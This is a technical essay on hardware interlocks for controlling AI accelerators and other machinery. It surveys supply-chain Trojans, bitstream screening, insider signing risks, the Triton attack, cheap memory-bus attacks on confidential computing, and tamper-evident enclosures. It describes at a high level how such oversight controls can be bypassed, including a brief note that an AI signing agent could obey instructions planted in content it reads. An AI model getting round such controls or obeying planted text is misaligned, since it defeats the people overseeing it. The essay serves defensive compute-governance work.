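The inspection also destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample and must install the rest unopened. Suppose a supplier altered 2,000 of the 10,000 interlock chips in Case A. If the regulator picked 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip would be about 99%. If the supplier altered only 20, because a few relays were enough for the company's purpose, the chance would be about 4%. If an altered chip was picked, the laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration.

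A Trojan in the original design would be in every chip, so any sample would contain it. But with no clean chip for comparison, the inspector would need the vendor's plans, which might also include the Trojan.

### Screening bitstreams with machine learning

Another approach is to look for statistical signs of a Trojan without recovering the circuit. Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues built BLADEI, a program that does this, and describe it in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (May 2026). It is meant for cloud services and devices that frequently load bitstreams from sources they can't fully trust.

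BLADEI classifies a bitstream as clean or malicious before the FPGA loads it. It calculates statistics for the whole file, including how often each byte value occurs. A neural network also examines a segment of 4,096 bytes, about a thousandth of a typical 3.86-megabyte file.

Stahle-Smith and colleagues made 1,383 bitstreams for one type of development board from 23 standard test designs, some with Trojans and some without. In the test, BLADEI caught 127 malicious files and missed 7. Its macro F1 score was 0.91 out of a possible 1. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious files caught, and the macro version averages the results for clean and malicious files with equal weight.

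This is a respectable result, but many of the files were different layouts of the same designs, so the score may not hold for an unfamiliar circuit. Stahle-Smith and colleagues have not yet tested BLADEI against deliberately disguised Trojans. They have published the program, so an attacker could check a file against it before sending the file. A well-encrypted file looks random, so the owner would also have to screen each bitstream before encrypting it.

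The bigger difficulty is that malicious bitstreams are probably rare. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious, and a screening program catches 95% of malicious files but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among a million files, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. A flagged file would therefore have only about a 0.2% chance of being malicious.

The assumed detection rate is close to BLADEI's 127 out of 134, but the assumed false-alarm rate may be too low. If the test used a fifth of the 1,383 files, as Stahle-Smith and colleagues describe, a score of 0.91 with only 7 misses implies about 18 false alarms among 143 clean files, or 13%. At that rate, the program would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every true alarm. For false alarms to equal true ones, the program could flag only about one clean file in 10,500.

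Passing the screening is some evidence that a file is safe. In the example with 5% false alarms, a pass lowers the chance that a file is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 190,000, provided the attacker has not tried to evade the program.

The owner of a motor gate has the source code, so they can rebuild the bitstream and compare every bit, which is a much better test than looking at the file's statistics. They could also investigate every alarm from a statistical check, since they may load only two or three bitstreams in the gate's lifetime.

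BLADEI takes 16.4 seconds per file on the development board, mostly to calculate the statistics. Stahle-Smith and colleagues estimate that a dedicated circuit could do that part in about 46 milliseconds. This speedup would help a busy cloud service but would not reduce false alarms.

### Assembly and delivery

An assembler can fit a counterfeit chip, add a component or load a different bitstream. Buying chips from the vendor's authorised distributors reduces the risk of counterfeits and is the most useful precaution in Case B, where no supplier is targeting the laboratory. The laboratory can also ask the assembler for a spare board, have someone who knows the design examine it closely, and compare the installed board with the spare.

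The buyer should load the keys and the approved bitstream and burn the protection fuses after delivery, so that the assembler never has the keys. A dishonest assembler might have burned some fuses already, for instance to install the fingerprint of its own public key. The technician should therefore read the fuses before loading anything, and reject any chip that isn't blank.

In Case A the regulator also has to count the accelerators because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, someone could divert some of them before the interlocks are added. Checking the interlocks, however carefully, would not catch this, since the diverted accelerators would have none. Building the interlock into the accelerator chip would make it harder to divert accelerators without one.

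### The US Defense Department's assurance levels

Few buyers can afford all these checks. The NSA has written guidance to help US Defense Department programmes decide how many they need for FPGAs and other custom chips. The guidance sets three levels of assurance, based on what would happen if the system failed or an adversary subverted it. Slides from the National Cryptologic Foundation describe the resulting confidence as acceptable, medium or high.

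| Level | Consequence of failure | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government capability falls, but essential military operations continue | Acceptable |
| 2 | Grave harm, and essential operations may suffer, but backups can take over | Medium |
| 3 | Extremely grave harm, possibly threatening the government's existence | High |

The NSA then considers what an attack would require of the adversary and how useful it would be. The least demanding attacks need one available point of access, public technology and few resources, while the most demanding need several points of access that are hard to reach and a national effort. An attack is more useful if it can disable or subvert a system rather than only degrade its performance, and if the attacker can control which systems it affects.

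A less important component can have a lower level than the whole system, but the NSA warns against assuming that a simple component is less important. Its example is a part that distributes power, which may be simple and hold no secrets but could cause a catastrophe if someone subverted it. A speed gate is similar. The NSA also says that no component should have a lower level than another with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. So if the motor's drive electronics accept every command from the gate without checking it, the gate needs at least the same level as the drive.

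NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the level 3 guide for FPGAs, adds threats that are technically feasible but expensive, such as changes to the design of a whole FPGA family or to the vendor's design software. The level 1 guide, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), does not include an altered chip family among its threats. A supplier's claim to meet "the NSA guidance" is therefore of little use unless the supplier specifies the level. The guidance also concerns manufacturing, so meeting even level 3 doesn't show that a gate can withstand an attack by someone who has it in a laboratory.

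NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists separate procedures for reviewing bought-in circuit blocks at each level. In August 2026 the agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips, with 18 categories that include design software and bought-in blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Replacing the FPGA with a custom chip would therefore not remove these risks.

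The robot arm in Case B probably falls below level 1. The NSA says its guidance does not apply to such systems, but suggests considering the level 1 measures anyway. In Case A, the level depends on how much harm the regulator thinks a secret training run could do. If the regulator believes such a run could threaten the country, it should use level 3 and assume that someone may have altered the vendor's chips or software without honest staff there noticing.

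### Using chips from several makers

Checks that rely on the vendor's own plans and software are weak against a compromised vendor. Petrie and Aarne suggest using processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs, which is one of the few defences that could still work. This resembles lock-step, a safety-engineering technique in which processors run the same instructions and a disagreement between them reveals a fault.

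For the motor gate, each maker's chip would receive the same speed command and decide whether to allow it. The level of protection depends on how the owner combines their decisions.

| Arrangement | Compromised chips needed to pass a forbidden command | Compromised chips needed to block a permitted one |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 |
| Two chips, both must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three chips, majority vote | 2 | 2 |
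| Three chips, all must agree | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all the chips to agree creates the sabotage risk that Petrie and Aarne warn about, because any one chip can then block a permitted command. Two chips that must agree are probably enough for a conveyor belt, but a cooling pump must not stop by mistake, which justifies the extra chip needed for the majority vote.

The part that compares the decisions must not become a new single point of failure, as a voting circuit on another FPGA would. Two chips that must agree need no voting circuit, because each can control its own relay, with both relays in series on the motor's power supply. Each chip should also monitor the command that reaches the motor. If the command passed through one chip and then the other, the second chip could override the first and send the motor any speed command.

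Comparing chips works well against accidental faults, which rarely affect different makers' chips in the same way at the same time. It is less reliable against deliberate changes, because two vendors may use the same factory or buy the same JTAG block. A mistake in the source code will appear in every chip, so they will all give the same wrong answer. Independent teams could each write their own version of the rule, which is practical for a speed limit but much harder for an interlock that encrypts network traffic.

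In Case A, two chips per interlock would mean 20,000 chips, two sets of design tools and two bitstreams to approve for every rule change. A fault in either chip could also cut off an accelerator. A regulator who takes the risk of a compromised vendor seriously should probably accept these drawbacks, because a false stop only delays the company's training, while a flaw hidden in a single vendor's chips could open all 10,000 interlocks at once.

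## Limiting insiders who can approve changes

Even a gate built with chips from two manufacturers will let the motor run at 900 revolutions per minute if an authorized person signs a bitstream with that limit for each chip. The signatures are genuine and the files are intact, so every technical check passes. Anyone who can approve changes to an interlock can also remove its protection, so the ability to reprogram it is its main vulnerability to insiders.

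*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) explains that a signature ties a file to an identified producer. However, only someone who knows the motor can judge whether 900 is a safe speed.

In 2021, Nvidia accidentally disabled one of its own restrictions with a correctly signed update. Its RTX 3060 graphics card had gone on sale with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that a month later, the company released a driver that lacked part of the limiter. The cards check signatures to stop people from bypassing the limiter, but they accepted this driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. A dishonest employee with access to the signing key could have done the same on purpose.

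### Four separate powers

An insider who controls the whole process needs no accomplice. The process for the motor gate involves four powers, and the owner should avoid giving them all to one person.

| Power | Possible misuse | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Hiding an exception in the source code | A second engineer reviews the code |
| Signing the bitstream | Approving a file that nobody has reviewed | Several people have to sign |
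| Installing it | Leaving an old version in some gates | Someone else reads the version from each gate |
| Switching the gate to maintenance mode | Leaving the gate open to changes | A physical key, an alarm and a record of each use |

Car makers already divide some of this work. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the car maker's root key authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. A supplier can then do its share of the work without holding the root key. But whoever controls the root key can still authorise anyone, and the security of every car in the fleet depends on how well the car maker guards its signing keys.

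A university laboratory is unlikely to assign four people to one robot arm. In Case B, two people are enough if the technician writes and installs the bitstream and a safety officer reviews it, signs it and keeps the cabinet key. The researcher with the deadline should do none of these jobs.

The AI system that the gate supervises should not be able to approve changes to the gate. Giving the signing job to a different AI agent is also risky. A hardware key store can stop thieves from copying a key, but *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) explains that it cannot distinguish the operator's request from one planted in something the agent read.

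### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers altered Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down when a process becomes dangerous. Their job is similar to the motor gate's, and engineers can reprogram them, though they are not FPGA interlocks.

The attackers moved through the plant's office and control networks to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). There they installed malware called Triton, which gave them complete remote control of the system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against one of the institute's employees. The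 indictment alleges that the malware was designed to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. As far as the public accounts show, the attackers were outsiders, but they gained a power that normally belongs to the plant's engineers.

Each controller has a physical key switch. Nobody can reprogram a controller while its switch is set to RUN or REMOTE, according to ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government report that uses another name for the malware. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) states that the malware could install itself only when the switch was set to PROGRAM.

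The plant had left the switch in PROGRAM during normal operation. Schneider's cybersecurity director, quoted in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018), called this probably the customer's most significant mistake. Schneider had an interest in blaming the customer, but the security company Dragos also reported the switch position in *TRISIS Malware* (2017). Taking the switch out of PROGRAM, a simple protection the plant already had, would probably have stopped the installation.

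ICS-CERT points out that plants change, so their engineers may have to reprogram the safety system fairly often. Engineers who turn a key every week to do this may eventually stop turning it back.

In August 2017, mistakes in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. Schneider's director thought it would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) quotes Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response, as saying that the attack affected six controllers and, at worst, could have released toxic hydrogen sulphide.

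The plant had missed an earlier warning when one safety system failed in June. Gutmanis blamed Schneider for treating the failure as a mechanical fault. Schneider replied that its staff had not been at the plant, and that the customer had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the power had erased their memory, so the laboratory found nothing wrong and sent them back.

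An SRAM FPGA also loses its configuration without power, so if a motor gate behaves strangely, a technician should try to record the fabric's contents as evidence before switching the gate off. The owner should store records of configuration changes outside the gate.

The FBI recommends procedures for changing the switch position, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in PROGRAM. These measures are sensible, although people learn to ignore an alarm that stays on for weeks. The motor gate's designer can do better by wiring the switch so that the motor cannot run while the gate is open to changes. Someone will then notice if a technician forgets to turn the switch back. This wiring won't work for a cooling pump, or for a plant that has to keep running during updates.

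Returning the switch to RUN also doesn't undo changes already made, and the switch doesn't protect against the person who holds its key.

### Requiring several signatures

The owner can protect against one dishonest signer by requiring several signatures. Suppose five people hold keys and the gate accepts an update only if at least three of them sign it. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, whether through bribery, threats or a stolen key, the chance that at least three are compromised is:

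10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders are compromised. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. A gate with a single key holder would have a 5% chance of compromise, about 43 times as high.

The owner also needs enough honest holders to be available when the gate needs a correction. If each is available 90% of the time, the same kind of calculation gives the last column:

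| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders are compromised | Chance that enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 99.999% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 99% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five holders makes both a bad approval and a blocked urgent correction less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five makes a bad approval very unlikely, but one dishonest or absent holder can then block an urgent correction.

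These figures depend on the holders being independent, which is the hardest condition to meet. If three of them work for the same company and follow its instructions, the company can approve any change. If all five use the same program to inspect updates, someone who tampers with that program can make it display a limit of 300 when the update they are signing sets a limit of 900. Holders may also face the same deadline or receive the same government order, and the third person to sign may assume that the first two read the code.

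Even a small risk shared by all the holders can outweigh their separate risks. If there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all five holders at once, the chance of a bad approval rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Using nine holders and requiring five signatures would reduce this only to about 1.0%, because the shared event would still compromise everyone. The owner would do better to choose holders with different employers and different software.

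Reproducible builds help with the software, because each key holder can rebuild the bitstream from the source code and sign only if the result matches the proposed file. Without this check, all the signatures may depend on the honesty of the engineer who built the file. The key holders still need to read the source code.

Many FPGAs cannot require more than one signature. An UltraScale chip, for instance, checks only one. The owner can still require several people to approve a change by splitting the private key into, for example, five shares, any three of which can produce an ordinary signature. The assessor should ask whether anyone has ever held the complete key, since that person may have kept a copy.

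In Case A, the threat statement allows for one key holder who is helping the AI company. The regulator could give the company one of the five keys, so that it would see every proposed change, and give the others to separate organisations. The company and its helper would then have two signatures, one fewer than they need. If the company had a second key, it and its helper could approve changes without anyone else.

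### Old versions, stolen keys and public logs

An insider may be able to do harm without a new signature by reinstalling an old approved file that is less safe. Some newer flash FPGAs have rollback protection, a version check that stops the installer from bringing back, for example, last year's limit of 900. The same check prevents the owner from reloading the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty, so the key holders have to approve the old rule again under a new version number.

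Nvidia's repair shows why rollback protection should be in place before it is needed. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company made new cards require driver 466.27 or later. Cards it had already sold could still use the faulty driver, 470.05. The faulty driver was released earlier but had a higher number because Nvidia numbered several branches of its software separately. A card that compared only those numbers would have accepted the faulty driver as newer. A gate should therefore use a separate security number that goes up with every approved release.

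If someone steals a signing key, the owner has to revoke it, which means making the gates stop accepting it. Software distributors prepare for this by using different keys for different jobs. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes two systems that do this. The Update Framework gives each role its own keys, and Diplomat keeps some keys offline and uses others for everyday signing. If someone steals an everyday key, the owner can use an offline key to authorize a replacement.

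Revoking a key is harder for a gate than for a laptop. A gate with no network connection will accept a stolen key until a technician visits. If the key's fingerprint is in a fuse and the chip has no room for another, the owner has to replace the chip. If the gate lets any three of five key holders change the list of holders, three dishonest holders can remove the two honest ones.

Public logs make it harder to approve changes secretly. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes systems that record a fingerprint of each release in a log that outsiders can check. The motor's owner could publish the fingerprint and source code of every approved bitstream, and an inspector could check the gate's configuration against the log. A log only exposes a bad update after someone has approved it, so the owner could also require a wait between publication and installation. A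 week would give outsiders time to object to a change from 300 to 900, but it would also delay urgent fixes.

### flexHEG's update process

The flexHEG proposal combines several of these controls because its designers expect the rules for AI accelerators to change. Petrie and Aarne propose that the Guarantee Processor accept an update only if enough members of a specified group have signed it. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while changing a number within an agreed range might require a smaller one. An update could also change the approvers or how many of them must agree.

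An accelerator's owner might ignore an update that makes the rules stricter. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring each accelerator to get a new licence periodically, with each licence stating the oldest version allowed. The Guarantee Processor would stop the accelerator if the licence expired or the version was too old. Licences could arrive by any route, so the accelerator wouldn't need an internet connection. With a three-month licence, the owner could delay an update for up to three months.

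*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the real governing authority. It lists a group of stakeholder representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent as possible holders. For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one approval. In their basic version, every approver must sign each new set of rules. This prevents a group of states from writing rules that harm one member, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

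The approvals would also expire after, say, three months, to keep everyone on the current rules. If the approvers could not agree on the next version, all the accelerators would lock. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the current version.

A state could itself be an insider that misuses extensions. If one signature were enough, it could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, having accelerators report their version, or keeping each approver's key in a device that would not sign two conflicting approvals. They leave the details of that device to future research.

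A more serious problem is that a state could bypass the rules on its own accelerators and then veto any change to those rules, while every other state remained bound by them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. This objection is strong because the veto that protects states from abuse would also let a cheating state keep its advantage.

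*flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) calls for updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. Approvers could sign a file in that time, but they could not review a complicated one. They could instead prepare a few emergency rules in advance and use the rapid updates only to switch them on. They would still need safeguards against false alarms, because an insider could use an emergency rule to shut down a rival's data centre.

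The update process exists only as a proposal with some sample code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites other researchers who call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

### Fixed or updatable rules

The owner can prevent bad updates by making the rule permanent, for instance with the locks that make a Microchip FPGA one-time programmable. No update could then raise the motor's limit, whether its signature was genuine or stolen. An insider could still plant a flaw before the owner sets the lock, or replace the whole chip, but replacing 2,000 chips would be much harder to hide than sending each one an update file.

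Making a rule permanent also makes its mistakes harder to fix. Suppose the owner discovers a year later that the gate passes the message that changes the drive's unit of speed. Someone could correct an updatable gate's list of permitted messages that afternoon, but a technician would have to replace the chip in a fixed one. That is tolerable for a single motor, but if each replacement in Case A took an hour, ten technicians would need 125 working days to fix all 10,000 interlocks, and the company could exploit the flaw in the meantime. An interlock that depends on complicated firmware, like the services AMD had to patch in 2025, will almost certainly need corrections.

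Fixing the circuit doesn't always remove the signing key, either, since embedded off-switches would still depend on whoever signs their licences.

The owner can also make part of the rule permanent. *Resourced Authority* proposes a hardware maximum that no licence can exceed, with adjustable limits below it. The motor could have a separate, permanent circuit that never allows more than 900 revolutions per minute, while the FPGA enforces the current limit of 300. An insider with every signing key could then triple the motor's speed but not raise it further. The permanent limit should be a speed at which the motor might wear out but wouldn't injure anyone.

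Petrie and Aarne consider the opposite guarantee, a basic level of computing that no update could take away from an accelerator's owner. This would protect owners from an authority that abused its power. But if the basic version had a security flaw, nobody could patch it without the owners' cooperation. Setting the level too high would also weaken the rules, and setting it too low would give owners little protection.

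Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, which would allow rules to become only more permissive. This would suit owners who fear new restrictions, but it would stop a regulator from tightening the rules after discovering new dangers. A motor gate could use the opposite ratchet, which would only let its speed limit go down. An insider could then never raise the limit, but could lower it to zero and force the owner to replace the chip.

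For the robot arm in Case B, a permanent speed limit is probably best, because the laboratory can afford to replace one chip if the limit is wrong. The marked area may have to change whenever the laboratory moves its equipment, so that part of the rule should stay adjustable behind the cabinet's key switch. The interlocks in Case A need to be updatable, because they handle encrypted network traffic and somebody will find bugs. The regulator should accept the insider risk of allowing updates only if it can name five key holders who don't answer to the same employer.

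## Protecting the board and wiring around the chip

Honest key holders can keep a bad rule out of the motor gate, but they cannot stop someone from connecting the motor to a different controller. The gate would still be intact and correctly signed, but it would no longer control the motor. An assessor therefore has to check what keeps the motor connected to the gate, as well as what protects the gate.

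The tie between an interlock and its accelerator is usually weakest when someone adds the interlock to finished equipment, because that equipment worked without it before and may still be able to. Petrie and Aarne expect a retrofitted interlock to be easier to separate than one built into the accelerator's chip. An attacker would probably need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine, to alter an interlock inside the chip. Spreading the interlock's circuits throughout the chip would make it even harder to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit.

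A designer retrofitting an interlock can make the resource depend on it. For example, the motor's drive electronics could reject any command that the gate had not signed, so wiring around the gate would not work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related idea for AI hardware called component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in an unapproved combination.

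Pairing has two drawbacks for the motor. The gate now holds a secret worth stealing, which a gate with a public rule could avoid. Someone could also replace the drive with an ordinary one that accepts any command. Pairing works best when the part that does the checking is expensive or hard to replace, like an AI accelerator, but a motor drive is usually neither. For the motor, a locked box around both the gate and the drive may protect it better than pairing.

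No interlock covers undeclared equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes collecting evidence of computation from a cluster's data traffic, leaves undeclared computers out of scope. The regulator in Case A would need other ways to look for an undeclared second data centre.

### Cheap attacks on exposed wiring

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, a set of processor features meant to keep a cloud customer's data secret even from the cloud company. The processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory and can sign a report, called an attestation, about the software it is running. The researchers attached a device to the wires between the processor and its memory, without opening the processor.

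| Attack | Protection defeated | Access needed | Published cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000, and 45 minutes to extract a signing key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000, and about three minutes |

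KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says that maintenance staff, for example, could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap equipment can be built from second-hand electronics.

The equipment's low price surprised even specialists. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of their equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. A 2024 threat statement that dismissed these attacks as too expensive would have been out of date a year later.

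An attacker with a stolen signing key can produce false attestations. Chuang and colleagues ran AI software that passed Nvidia's Confidential Computing check even though it had no protection.

The chip makers mostly replied that physical attacks are not their responsibility. Intel (2025) said the first two attacks were outside the protection it offers and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it pointed to a memory-integrity feature on some newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk. An Intel spokesman said that fully protecting memory against physical attacks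 would make the hardware significantly more expensive to own.

This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company because, as Rezabek (2026) points out, such customers already trust the data centre's operator not to attack the hardware. But the marketing has not always matched the stated limits. Goodin found Nvidia claiming that its protection covered "anyone with physical access to the servers". AMD sets a similar limit for its 7-Series FPGAs, declining to guarantee the secrecy of bitstreams once someone else has the chip.

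Some services have responded by requiring proof that a processor is in a known data centre. This helps a customer who fears that a criminal is running the server at home, but it does not help in Case A, where the regulator already knows where the servers are and the adversary owns the building.

Researchers continue to find attacks of this kind. The Hacker News describes DDRop, which works against current Intel and AMD server protections using a device that costs under $200 to build. The memory encryption on these servers does not guarantee that data is the latest version rather than an old copy, a property called freshness.

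Newer AI hardware encrypts more of its wiring. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. Encryption alone may not detect altered or outdated data, so a buyer should ask whether the system does. Encrypted links could make a retrofitted interlock less useful, because the interlock could not read the traffic it is meant to check. The regulator would need Nvidia's help to give the interlock the decryption keys.

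None of these attacks involved an FPGA interlock. A speed gate is small enough to keep all its working data inside the chip, so it has no memory wires to protect. A network interlock may need external memory. If it does, its designer should explain what would happen if someone read or changed the data on the wires to that memory.

### The flash chip next door

A neighbouring chip can also weaken a secure one. Most modern PCs have a trusted platform module, or TPM, which protects keys and limits how often someone can guess a PIN. In many PCs, it runs as firmware inside the processor and stores its records, including the number of wrong guesses, in a separate flash chip on the motherboard.

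Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) found in *Hello Again* that someone with physical access to the PC could undo the limit on guesses through that flash chip. They used a custom board they describe as low-cost. At the speeds they measured, finding a four-digit Windows Hello PIN would take at most 40 hours instead of 69 days. A six-digit PIN for BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, would take at most 20 days instead of 19 years. They demonstrated the attack on two laptops, one AMD and one Intel.

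The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports that Werling and colleagues told AMD about a flaw in its firmware in February 2026. AMD confirmed the flaw on 17 November 2026 and planned fixes for most of the affected chips by February 2027. Winbond, which makes one of the affected flash chips, said it was evaluating the problem and might revise the silicon, but did not commit to a fix. Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate in severity and agreed to raise its recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six, which slows guessing but does not fix the flaw.

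A motor gate may have a version number that stops someone from reloading last year's limit of 900. If the gate stores that number in a neighbouring chip, its rollback protection depends on that chip and the wires to it. The designer should keep the number inside the FPGA if the FPGA model allows it.

Pairing can also complicate repairs. When the flash chip in one of the test laptops failed, Werling and colleagues could not simply solder on a new one, because the processor accepted only the chip it was paired with. The manufacturer said its repair process only allowed replacing the whole board. The owner of a paired gate and drive should decide in advance who can pair a new part, because anyone with that ability could also pair the wrong one.

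### From seals to self-destruction

The simplest protection for exposed wiring is a closed box with a numbered seal. The seal doesn't keep anyone out, but if it is hard to copy, an inspector with a record of the original can tell that someone has opened the box. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. They say some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

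A more advanced enclosure has a conductive mesh, a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth inside the walls. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), which changes if someone drills through the wall. Another design measures how radio waves behave inside the box, but its developers tested the prototype only with metal probes.

Early meshes needed a battery because they had to be monitored constantly. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), which is unrelated to the WireTap attack, explains that this shortened the device's life and made it more sensitive to its surroundings.

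Newer meshes can do without the battery by acting as a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Manufacturing gives each mesh slightly different capacitances. At start-up, the device measures them and calculates a key from them, which it uses to decrypt its other keys. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the right key, even if the damage happened while the power was off.

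The term PUF can mislead buyers, because some PUFs derive a key only from irregularities in the chip's own memory cells. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that this kind of PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering. It also doesn't protect the wires outside the chip. Buyers should ask what a device's PUF measures.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a PUF enclosure may take seconds to calculate its key, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may still need active sensors. The key must also unlock something the device cannot work without. They consider using the key to encrypt the accelerator's firmware, but one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak a copy that would work on every device.

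The same problem arises with the motor. If opening the box destroys the key to the gate's bitstream, the gate stops working, but that doesn't hinder an attacker who meant to bypass it. The enclosure should protect the key that signs commands for the drive. Opening the box would then destroy that key, and the drive would accept no commands.

Active sensors can detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. They may measure radiation, voltage, laser light, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading them out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single part. Dalrymple also suggests having the enclosure generate ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to hide any signals that leak out. The Chypnosis attack defeated sensors inside the chip by manipulating the chip's power supply, so the enclosure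 should surround the power circuitry too.

The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone unplugs the device. The device cannot safely ignore a dead battery, because an attacker might wait for it to run down. Limited battery life is manageable for accelerators, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes last about three years. A motor gate might have to run for twenty years, so its owner needs a safe way to replace the battery.

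The right response to tampering depends on what the owner fears. To stop a thief from reading data, the device should erase the data and its keys. Petrie and Aarne add that somebody must also learn of the tampering, so that nobody puts a compromised accelerator back into service. They suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and that staff investigate when the signal stops.

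Erasing keys may not be enough when a state wants to keep using the accelerator without its rules. For this case, Petrie and Aarne consider ways to destroy it before the attacker reaches the interlock:

- Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts. A retrofitted enclosure could use this method.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses inside the chip could switch permanently to a setting in which the chip cannot work. The manufacturer would have to design them in.
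- A reactive material on the chip could burn its critical parts, which is the most experimental option.

Dalrymple wants a device to "fail bricked" when someone cuts it open, meaning that it can neither compute nor reveal its data. This makes sense for an accelerator, because the attacker wants its computing power. But destroying a motor gate would be pointless if the motor could run without it.

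### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A speed gate gives off so little heat that its maker can seal it in a closed box, but an AI accelerator is much harder to enclose because it gives off far more. Petrie and Aarne put a single Nvidia B200 at up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater. At that rate, the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack would produce about 86 kilowatts.

Enclosing only the interlock would avoid trapping the accelerator's heat but leave the connection between them exposed. The enclosure therefore has to contain the accelerator too, and let heat out without letting tools in. A thin barrier could sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat very well. A larger box could let air in and out through metal-coated foam with no straight path through it. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed loop inside could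 transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

Larger enclosures are easier to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, but they are also more likely to contain something that needs repair. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, an enclosure around a single accelerator would have an interruption about every five years, and one around a rack of 72 about every 26 days. Not every interruption requires a technician to open the hardware, but a rack that nobody is allowed to open would soon contain failed parts.

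Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72, whose accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips. If technicians do open enclosures, someone has to reseal them, and the regulator in Case A should not leave that to the company.

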